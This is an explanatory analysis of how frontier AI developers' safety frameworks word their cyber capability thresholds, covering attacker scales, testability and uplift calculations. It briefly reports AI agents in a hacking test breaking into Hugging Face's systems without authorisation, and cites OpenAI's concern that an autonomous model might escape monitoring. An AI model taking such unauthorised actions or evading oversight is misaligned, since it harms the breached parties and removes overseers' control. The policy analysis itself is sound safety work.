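# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind name attackers in their cyber capability thresholds

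## Cyber capability thresholds and the scales that grade attackers

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out when a model is capable enough of severe harm to need stronger safeguards. "Frontier" models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Most frameworks cover a few kinds of harm, typically biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each, the developer sets a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A cyber threshold can describe an attacker whom the model helps, such as a beginner who becomes a competent hacker or a state agency that works faster, or it can describe only what the model does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind currently name no attacker in their cyber thresholds, while Anthropic, which defines attackers for biological weapons, has no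 cyber threshold.

METR, a research nonprofit, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one, and four more have joined them since. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the policies as nested if-then commitments: if a model reaches the level, then the developer owes the safeguards it listed beforehand. Some of these limit what users can get out of the product. The developer may train the model to refuse, watch its output or admit only verified customers. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do, against theft. Nine of the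 twelve policies also contain conditions for holding back a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Zhang's example of a strong response is Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. (Anthropic did this with no cyber threshold in its policy, so the case illustrates the safeguard better than the trigger.)

Developers test models for hacking ability because it is both useful and dangerous. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it or help a stranger break in, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Owners also have little time to make repairs. By May 2025, attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days,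 according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even a small percentage increase would be a large sum.

Test results also go out of date quickly. RAND, a US research organisation, gave people a set of hacking exercises and found no statistically significant benefit from AI help. It then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total.

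### The four parts of a threshold

A complete cyber threshold specifies four things: the attacker, what the model does, the target, and the uplift, which is how much the model adds to what the attacker could do without it. The tools the attacker has without the model are the baseline. Developers can leave some of these parts out. For example, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) defines capability thresholds as performance levels at which new or more scalable cyber hazards become feasible. Under this definition, a threshold can name an attacker but doesn't have to.

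"What the model does" can mean finding a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it), writing an exploit (a working method of using a flaw to gain access or control), or carrying out a whole attack from first entry to final damage. A model can improve more at one of these than at another. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that put the model about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits but found its lead less clear at finding flaws.

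Targets range from a neglected web server to a bank with a full-time security team. Several developers refer to "hardened" targets, meaning systems with strong, maintained defences, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges limited consensus on what good security practice is.

Developers have also measured uplift against different baselines: internet search, the tools available in a fixed past year, and a world without generative AI. A baseline tied to a fixed year stays the same as new models are released. If the baseline is instead updated to include rival models, each new model may add only a little uplift, even if the combined uplift from successive models is large.

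Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which attacker the threshold names. An invented threshold might read, "With the model, a person with no security training can break into a company that is months behind on its software updates, and could not do so with a search engine and free hacking tools." Suppose that a model explains known attacks step by step and corrects commands that fail, but never finds a new flaw. In an invented trial, 1 beginner in 20 gets in without the model and 12 in 20 get in with it, so the model has crossed the threshold. Now suppose the threshold names "a team of ten experienced criminals" instead. If 18 of 20 such teams get in without the model and 19 with it, the same model has not crossed the threshold.

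A threshold that names a weaker attacker is not always stricter. A model might point out subtle flaws in well-defended software but describe them in a form that only a specialist can use. That would help the criminals a good deal without helping the beginner.

A rise in success rates also says little about harm until someone multiplies it by the number of attacks and the damage each one does. Anterola and colleagues write the added yearly harm from one type of attack as

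ΔH = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. Suppose that beginners make 10,000 attempts a year, that the model triples their success rate from 1 to 3 percent, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The model then adds $10 million of harm. Suppose also that states make ten attempts a year at something vital, that the model lifts their success rate from 50 to 60 percent, and that each success costs $1 billion. Here it adds $1 billion. (All these numbers are invented.) The beginners got by far the larger proportional uplift, and the states account for a hundred times the added harm. Whether a threshold should catch a crowd of newly able beginners or a single attacker capable of something enormous is a question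 that the Frontier Model Forum lists as open.

### People who misuse a model and people who steal one

Attackers appear in frameworks in two roles, and the same words can describe both. A misuser opens an account, types requests and has to get past refusals, monitoring and bans. A thief breaks into the developer's systems, copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere without those restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the main difficulty for a thief is stealing the weights.

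Refusals and bans can only stop misusers, and server security can only stop thieves. A developer may also worry about different people in each role, mainly beginners as misusers, because they have the most to gain from the product, and mainly state agencies as thieves, because few others could break in. So when a framework's security chapter mentions a state, a reader cannot infer that the cyber threshold is about states. The roles are easy to mix up. Zhang collects descriptions of misusers from twelve policies, and those for biological and chemical weapons include a Google DeepMind remark about how unlikely such people are to steal a model.

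The distinction between attackers who misuse a model and attackers who steal its weights disappears for open-weight models, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back.

### Two scales for attackers

Several developers and researchers have borrowed a scale from RAND's 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security staff and security engineers at AI companies, and sorted hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

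| Class and RAND's title | Staff | Budget, up to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | $1,000 | Several days |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | $10,000 | Several weeks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | $1 million | Several months |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | $10 million | A year |
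| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | Years |

RAND's OC classes grade operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run OC5 operations only for a handful of their highest priorities. When a skilled group attacks targets at random, the operation counts as OC1. Each class includes everything "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team it describes, so OC1 includes complete beginners even though RAND defines it by a person with some professional experience. RAND adds that the classes are points on a continuum, and that a class's definition overrides its title where the two seem to disagree.

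RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* also has a table estimating how likely each class is to succeed at each kind of attack, which gives a rough idea of what attackers could do before AI helped them much. RAND put the chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day at no more than 20 percent for OC1, 20 to 40 percent for OC2, 60 to 80 percent for OC3, and above 80 percent for OC4 and OC5. A model that reliably finds zero-days would greatly improve an amateur's chances and add little to a state's success rate on that step, though it might save the state time and money. These expert estimates date from 2024 and assume the victim is an average technology company with ordinary defences. The stronger classes would presumably gain more from such a model against a hardened target.

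*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes to the theft of research know-how. Its experts judged some methods feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords and tricking employees, mainly because these methods exploit the defender's mistakes.

RAND's scale should be applied to misusers with care, because RAND states that misuse through a developer's legitimate interfaces is outside the report's scope. The definitions reflect this. OC3 groups disgruntled employees with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, which matters for guarding weights but is irrelevant to judging who gains from a chatbot. State operations in OC4 and OC5 also draw on legal cover and the interception of communications, which no model can supply by writing code. Anterola and colleagues built a separate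 scale for misusers, AT1 to AT5, with altered resource profiles, and warn that its classes are not equivalent to RAND's.

The NCSC's grouping is coarser, and it was about misusers from the start. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, sorts them into three groups. The top group is highly capable states. The middle group contains other capable states, organised crime, and companies that sell hacking services to governments. The last group contains less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause). The NCSC describes each group's skill and resources in a few words, such as "novice cyber skills, limited resource", and gives no staff numbers or budgets. It also states how much it expected AI to help each group at each stage of an attack over the following two years. It expected the least skilled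 group to gain the most in phishing and similar deception, from a low base. It expected that group to get no uplift in moving through a network after the first break-in, and the other two groups to get minimal uplift.

The two scales group mid-level attackers differently. RAND puts the best criminal groups in OC3 and many state-sponsored groups in OC4, whereas the NCSC puts a weaker state and a strong criminal gang at the same level. The NCSC's grouping is a useful reminder that "state" describes who employs the hackers, not how good they are. RAND's scale has the advantage that two people can check a team against it.

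Everyday words for attackers can cover several levels of these scales. "Unsophisticated" could mean a complete beginner, RAND's amateur with a little professional experience, or the NCSC's hacker-for-hire. OC1 is the most natural reading, though some people would stretch the word to OC2. "State-program level", in the sense of a government's own hacking organisation with a large staff, a large budget and plenty of time, begins at OC4, though on the NCSC's grouping it might begin lower. Between OC4 and the top of OC5, staff increases tenfold and budget a hundredfold. Neither term covers OC3, the ten professionals with a million dollars, so a framework that provided only for beginners and states would leave out organised criminals.

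Zhang doubts that a single scale is enough and proposes grading attackers separately on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND's scale offers no obvious way to rank a lone expert with no funds against a rich group with no expertise. AI may also help the two in very different ways, since a model can make up for missing skill much more readily than for missing money. RAND acknowledges that its single scale is a simplification, but defends it as a means of rough comparison. The simplification seems reasonable for a threshold, which has to be worded briefly, as long as the developer gives the numbers along with the label.

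### When a threshold is testable

A threshold is testable if competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict on whether a model has crossed it. Because the assessors share all the evidence, only the threshold's wording can cause them to disagree. A testable threshold can still be set at a foolish level. Anterola and colleagues complain that outsiders often lack the evidence because companies rely on internal tests, but that is a separate problem.

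The Frontier Model Forum notes that several of its members' thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that developers have to use their own judgement about how much that is. Naming an attacker does not solve this if the name is just as vague. Zhang asks what makes someone an expert, or well-resourced, and argues that without answers a developer's promise of realistic testing never becomes "a checkable criterion". Vague names also make tests harder to score fairly. Evaluators may count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five tries, or once in a hundred, and which of these is fair depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

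Even with good definitions, experts can disagree about uplift. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would add to the risk in a single attack scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Their estimates varied especially widely for quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker and the size of the damage.

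A threshold set at the level of a state program is also harder to test than one set at the level of a beginner. A developer can measure uplift for OC1 by recruiting beginners and amateurs, giving half of them the model and comparing the two groups' results after several days. Nobody can do the same for OC4. Twenty teams of 100 people, each with a year and $10 million, would cost $200 million, and the hackers best suited to the job already work for governments. Assessors would have to extrapolate from smaller tests, and the people RAND consulted agreed much less closely about what OC4 and OC5 can do than about OC1 to OC3.

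A threshold could avoid these problems by specifying a test score instead of an attacker. Anterola and colleagues propose such a rule for the lowest of several levels. Their test is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which no model had completed before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has since completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Safeguards would be required once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. The software set-up, number of trials and computing budget would all be fixed in advance. The budget matters because success keeps rising as the model gets more computing to work with. To count as distinguishable from zero, the rate must have a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for a success rate estimated from few trials, whose lower end is above zero. For 2 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. This requirement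 is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but the lower end rises above zero as soon as a single attempt succeeds, so one full completion would be enough.

Two assessors would still agree on whether that had happened, so the rule is testable, because it concerns a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues call the simulation the best public proxy available but say it does not directly estimate success in real crime. Assessors would have to infer from the score whether an amateur with a thousand dollars could now shut down a hospital, and they may disagree again about that inference.

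## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: thresholds that name no attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which model abilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, replaced a beta version from December 2023. *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

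Each kind of ability has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. In cybersecurity, a High model also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale inside the company.

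### The wording of High and Critical

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant ...".

The Critical threshold also has two conditions, and a model need meet only one. A model meets the zero-day condition if, with tools but "without human intervention", it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It meets the novel-attack condition if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks" from start to finish against hardened targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

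High and Critical both omit the attacker, one of the four parts of a complete threshold. Both describe what the model does and, loosely, the target. High also implies some uplift, because a model can only remove an "existing" bottleneck by changing the present situation, but OpenAI gives no date or list of tools to compare with. Critical involves no comparison, so a model that can do what the threshold describes is Critical whether or not some human team could already do it.

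The word "bottlenecks" implies an attacker without naming one, and different attackers have different bottlenecks, so an assessor has to choose whose to consider. A beginner lacks skill. A ransomware gang may have the skill but too few people to attack fifty companies at once. A state agency may have plenty of both but be short of zero-days it is willing to use up. A model that ran fifty ordinary break-ins in parallel would remove the gang's bottleneck but do little about the state agency's.

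### What a tester would have to decide

OpenAI leaves most of the qualifying words in these thresholds undefined, and several of them could change a verdict.

To test a model against a "reasonably hardened" target, a tester has to decide which defences the target has. One tester might accept a company that installs software updates within a week but has nobody watching its network at night, because that is typical. Another might insist on round-the-clock monitoring. A model could easily break into the first company but fail against one with that monitoring. The Critical threshold drops "reasonably", which suggests stronger defences, but OpenAI does not indicate how much stronger.

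Even one document can use "hardened" in different ways. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI's experts describe how Astra broke into a browser and an operating-system kernel they call hardened. The card also reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" in its own tests of the model. The results are compatible because the targets differed, but an assessor who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have doubted that the model was Critical.

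"Operationally relevant" vulnerabilities are presumably those that someone could use in a real attack, so the tester has to decide who the attacker is. Nearly any attacker could use a flaw in a program that ten thousand companies expose to the internet. A flaw in one type of industrial controller that can only be used from inside the plant is useless to most criminals but could be very valuable to a military planner. The tester also has to decide whether flaws that are already public count. "Discovery" suggests finding unknown flaws, but it could also include scanning a network for known flaws that the owner never fixed.

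To apply the word "many", a tester needs a number and a denominator. Three systems out of three attempted might be more impressive than thirty out of a thousand. The tester must also decide whether to count products or installations, because one flaw in a common operating system can expose millions of machines. It is also unclear whether "critical systems" means only systems like power grids and hospital networks, or also the browsers and operating systems they run.

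Security teams commonly grade flaws from low to critical severity. By "all severity levels", OpenAI presumably means "up to and including the most severe", since a literal reading would exclude a model that found only the worst flaws. A tester still has to decide whether one flaw of the top grade is enough or whether the model must find them regularly.

"Novel" is probably the hardest word to apply. Most attacks combine known techniques in an order nobody has tried on that target. Almost any successful attack will qualify if a new combination counts as novel, but very few will if the technique itself must be new. OpenAI's examples are novel zero-days and novel methods of command-and-control, the channels attackers use to direct machines they have broken into. The zero-day example doesn't narrow the meaning much, since every zero-day is new by definition.

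OpenAI gave "without human intervention" a workable meaning when it tested Astra. Its experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not supply ideas or steer the research. Two assessors could apply that rule and agree. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post announcing the Critical verdict, also contains a looser summary, in which the model works "without a person guiding each step". Taken literally, this would allow a person to guide some steps. The summary also refers to "well-protected systems" and omits "critical" and the severity levels. The post repeats the official conditions further down, so the summary doesn't replace them, but anyone who relied on the summary would have a lower threshold in mind.

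Besides the wording of its thresholds, OpenAI uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it fixed beforehand as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, receives the results and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or request a deeper investigation. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation. The finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Such judgment is sensible when tests are imperfect, but it means that an outside panel with the same test results could reach a different verdict without making a mistake, so the thresholds are not strictly testable.

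### Novices and experts in the biological thresholds

In the same document, OpenAI's biological and chemical thresholds do specify whom the model would be helping. A model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. It counts assistance as "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what these people could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

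A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's standard is a new agent as dangerous as those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. An alternative condition for Critical involves no attacker. A model meets it if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention.

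| Threshold | Attacker | What the model does | Target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, High | None | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations | Undated ("existing") |
| Cyber, Critical | None | Develops zero-day exploits or carries out novel attacks by itself | Hardened | None |
| Biological and chemical, High | Novice | Helps to create a known threat | None | Tools of 2021 |
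| Biological and chemical, Critical | Expert, or none if the model works alone | Helps to develop a new threat, or produces a biological one | None | None |

Naming the novice helps OpenAI choose its tests. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reasons that one of the main obstacles to creating such threats is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge needed to work out why an experiment has failed. It therefore tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work. For one test, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used themselves and introduced 156 errors for the model to find. The indicative threshold is 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 48 percent. The cyber thresholds name no attacker, so testers choosing cyber tests cannot tell which obstacle matters most.

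The biological wording is also incomplete. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a review of version 2, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, points out that OpenAI does not specify whether it means a model that enables 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The laboratory tests don't settle this, because they compare the model with experts and OpenAI has to assume that a novice could follow expert advice in the lab. Still, a researcher could measure the uplift in a trial of people with basic training, using a harmless substitute task. The wording of the cyber thresholds doesn't imply any such trial.

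### Attackers in OpenAI's stated reasons

Next to each threshold, OpenAI describes the harm it fears. For High in cybersecurity, it cites "malicious cyber activity" in general and the danger that automation will upset the balance between attack and defence. It also warns that, without any outside attacker, a model able to act on its own for long periods might escape OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk.

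OpenAI does mention attackers in its reasons for the Critical threshold. It warns that exploits for all software "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", who might target military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A unilateral actor is one who can act without anyone else's cooperation or consent. The term isn't limited by skill or money, so it could cover a teenager, a small extremist group or a government.

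OpenAI probably has someone weaker than a major state in mind. It defines Critical in general as a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, contrasts "unprecedented new pathways" to harm with the existing pathways that a High model amplifies. Yet RAND had already estimated that well-funded states had a high chance of finding and exploiting zero-days. The same ability would be unprecedented in the hands of one person, or on a scale that no state has managed. OpenAI's published reasons support both readings.

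OpenAI also refers to attackers in explaining how it selects and tests dangerous abilities. One criterion for tracking an ability is that the harm is not already possible without frontier AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI also designs its tests to show what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of a model, so testers use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI in effect assumes an attacker who is good at extracting a model's abilities, but does not specify how much that attacker knows about hacking.

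### From four levels to two

The beta version included more about people. OpenAI (2023) graded cyber risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical and gave a reason for each level. At Low, a model helped mainly with work other than programming, such as translation. At Medium, it increased "the productivity of operators" on key hacking tasks, for example by more than halving the time needed. These tasks included turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network and avoiding detection.

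The Medium threshold therefore had a human user, a measurable uplift and an obvious baseline, the same person working without the model. A tester could time professional hackers on the same tasks with and without the model. If a task took ten hours without it and four with it, the model would have passed the twofold mark. Some questions would remain, such as whether the saving had to appear on every task or only on average, but they are much smaller than what "novel" means.

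OpenAI's reasons for Medium and High in the beta also described a wide range of attackers. At Medium, they covered professionals as well as low-level, "potentially state" actors who rely on known methods. OpenAI's example was Russian disinformation groups. At High, the model could by itself develop valuable exploits against hardened targets or carry out an operation from a detailed plan. OpenAI argued that such exploits would be "usable by actors of many skill levels".

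Medium had little practical effect, because OpenAI could still release a model at that level. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it was refining its risk thresholds. Two months later it dropped Low and Medium in version 2, saying they had played no operational part in its work. That was a fair description, but the change also removed the only cyber level that measured help to a person. OpenAI could instead have kept Medium and attached some safeguards to it.

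OpenAI also reworded the two remaining levels. In the beta, High covered exploits for hardened platforms, such as one that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. Version 2 requires only "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities or "reasonably hardened" targets, which looks like a lower bar. For Critical, the beta required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which no tester could confirm. Version 2 reduced this to many hardened critical systems, but OpenAI only partly updated the accompanying rationale, which still refers to exploits "for all software". The wording of the novel-attack condition did not change.

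### The automation objection

Stein-Perlman calls the High cyber threshold vague and objects that it requires "automating". He argues that a model might "massively boost humans" before it automates cyber operations, and that such a boost would be dangerous in itself.

The gap could be large. Suppose a break-in takes a criminal team 100 hours of skilled work. A model does 95 hours of that work, and the team spends the other five calling the victim's help desk and deciding what to do when the defenders notice something. The team can now attempt twenty times as many break-ins in the same working time. If the success rate and the damage per success stay the same, the harm also grows twentyfold, even though nobody has automated an operation from end to end.

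The word "including" weakens the objection. OpenAI describes a model that removes bottlenecks "including by automating" operations or the work on vulnerabilities, so automation is grammatically an example and not a requirement. The model in the invented case removes a shortage of skilled labour, which is surely a bottleneck, so on this reading it is High. However, OpenAI gives no example without automation, and its stated reason for the threshold also centres on "automating and scaling" existing attacks. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about models that assist people without replacing them.

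OpenAI has applied its High threshold somewhat more broadly than the strictest reading would allow, and evidently doesn't require complete automation of attacks on well-defended systems. It treated its GPT-5.6 models as High although, according to their system card, they could find vulnerabilities and "pieces of exploits" but could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This doesn't fully answer Stein-Perlman, because the models might still have qualified by automating attacks on weaker targets or the search for flaws.

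The objection is stronger at Critical, because the zero-day condition explicitly excludes human help. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra system card that researchers who use AI agents to look for vulnerabilities normally work alongside them, suggesting where to look, contributing expertise and steering them away from dead ends. OpenAI deliberately excluded such help from its expert-led tests. A model that failed alone might succeed with an hour of guidance a day. It would still count as High at most, even though a skilled team could use it to break into the same hardened systems.

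How much this matters depends on the safeguards at High. Stein-Perlman himself considers cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably be noticed before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This reasoning does not apply to stolen or openly published weights. He also thought Critical sounded "extremely high", but less than a year and a half later OpenAI found that Astra had reached it.

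### The case for leaving the attacker out

The best argument for OpenAI's wording is that a cyberattack no longer needs a human attacker. In 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though nobody had misused the agents. A threshold that required uplift to a novice or a state would not cover such an event. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI lists two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious actors who use the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A threshold that describes the model's abilities covers both.

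Complete automation also makes the attacker's skill much less important. If a model can plan and carry out an attack from a one-line goal, a beginner can start the attack as easily as an expert, so naming either in the novel-attack condition would add little. Money could still matter, because long runs with many agents are expensive, but a developer can measure the cost of a run without specifying who would pay for it.

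A threshold that names no attacker is also quicker to test. OpenAI releases models often and wants automated tests that can keep up. It can run a model against a browser in a laboratory within days, much faster than it could organise a trial with human attackers. Leaving out the attacker also avoids naming the wrong one, such as beginners when the model mostly helps specialists.

These arguments are strong for Critical, where the model works alone, and weaker for High. Below full automation, people still do part of the work, and what they can achieve depends on their skill, numbers and time. Because the threshold does not specify these, each assessor has to make assumptions about them when interpreting "bottlenecks" and "operationally relevant". OpenAI could keep the present wording for models that act alone and add a condition for models that assist people, naming a group and a measured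 time saving, much as the beta did at Medium.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in had shown weaknesses in the company's controls, and that on 7 August the company had concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite already in progress. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building.

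The novel-attack condition in the cyber thresholds comes from the 2023 beta, but the current wording of High dates from 2025. Both articles date most of the framework to 2023, which is only partly right for the cyber thresholds.

OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was less definite than the headlines. In it, OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and deployment, but gives no date for publishing the revision and proposes no new thresholds. The planned changes mostly concern what OpenAI does with a dangerous model, and the emphasis on models that misbehave during training gives OpenAI little reason to start naming human attackers.

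OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 thresholds still apply. It applied the same two Critical conditions to Astra in September, after announcing the changes. In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, though it did not commit to this. Astra became Critical before OpenAI had updated the framework.

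## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: its wording and its tests

Google DeepMind named an attacker in one of its first cyber thresholds and later removed the reference. The company calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need for that harm to occur.

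Google published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says this made Google the third frontier developer with such a policy. Google followed it with version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.1 was apparently still in force in October 2026, because Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a category of threshold that Google introduced in that version.

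| Version | Threshold | Wording | Attacker | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Cyber autonomy | "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" | None | Not stated |
| 1.0, May 2024 | Cyber enablement | "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | Amateur | Not stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Cyber autonomy | "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture" | None | Not stated |
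| 2.0, February 2025 | Cyber uplift | "cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" for high-impact attacks | None | AI tools of 2024 |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Cyber uplift | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | None | No generative AI |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Cyber uplift | Same as 3.0 | None | No generative AI |

### Amateurs and automation in version 1.0

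A model reached the autonomy threshold of version 1.0 if it could carry out opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations entirely by itself. Google pointed out that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, so automation would mainly make them cheaper and more numerous. A model reached the enablement threshold if it could help amateurs carry out attacks they could not manage alone, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. Google reasoned that these attacks took significant expertise and effort throughout, but that models with better programming and tool use could help amateurs through the difficult steps.

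The wording of the enablement threshold nearly specifies a test for it, in which amateurs would try to shut down a simulated power company, some with the model and some without.

In its biological thresholds, Google defined an expert as someone with a PhD or more, but it did not define an amateur or specify what share of amateurs had to succeed. Suppose that none of 20 amateurs succeeds without the model and 3 of another 20 succeed with it. One assessor might conclude that the model enables amateurs. Another might reply that the difference could be chance, since with groups of 20, a standard two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs at least five successes against none. A larger trial would settle the question of chance, but the assessors could still disagree about the required share.

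The autonomy threshold was even easier to test, because testing it required no volunteers. A tester could build a few badly defended networks and count how many the model broke into on its own. "Limited security posture" is vague, but weak defences are easier to specify than strong ones. A list of missing software updates and reused passwords would probably satisfy most assessors.

### A tenfold cut in costs in version 2.0

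In version 2.0, Google kept two cyber thresholds and rewrote both in terms of cost. In the new autonomy threshold, full automation became only one example of how a model might "drastically reduce the cost" of an attack on a weakly defended organisation. This wording avoids the objection that Stein-Perlman later made to OpenAI's High threshold, because a model that does most of the work for a human team drastically reduces the cost even if the team has to finish the job.

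The uplift threshold replaced the one about amateurs. A model reached it if it assisted significantly with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024. Google's examples of high impact were stealing or deleting sensitive information held by organisations with strong security, disrupting their key systems, and causing predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure.

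Google also had a different attacker in mind for the uplift threshold. It justified the threshold by saying that a model could help "fairly well-resourced threat actors" attack governments, critical businesses and infrastructure at lower cost, and so more often. A cost ratio suits such attackers because they can already carry out the attack at some cost, whereas an amateur who could not do it at any price has no starting cost to divide by ten. A model that turned amateurs into capable attackers but saved professionals little money would have crossed the 2024 enablement threshold and might not have crossed the 2025 uplift threshold.

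The tenfold figure gives testers something to calculate. Suppose that stage i of an attack costs cᵢ and that the model removes a fraction aᵢ of that cost. If running the model costs almost nothing, the ratio of the old cost to the new one is

R = Σcᵢ / Σcᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

and the model reaches the threshold if R is at least 10, which means that no more than a tenth of the original cost can remain. Take an invented attack that costs $1 million. The attackers spend $600,000 on finding a flaw and writing an exploit, $250,000 on moving through the victim's network unnoticed and $150,000 on everything else. A model that takes over all the exploit work reduces the cost to $400,000, a ratio of 2.5. If it also takes over the movement through the network, $150,000 remains and the ratio is 6.7, which is still too low. The model would have to take over part of the miscellaneous work as well, however impressive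 it was at writing exploits.

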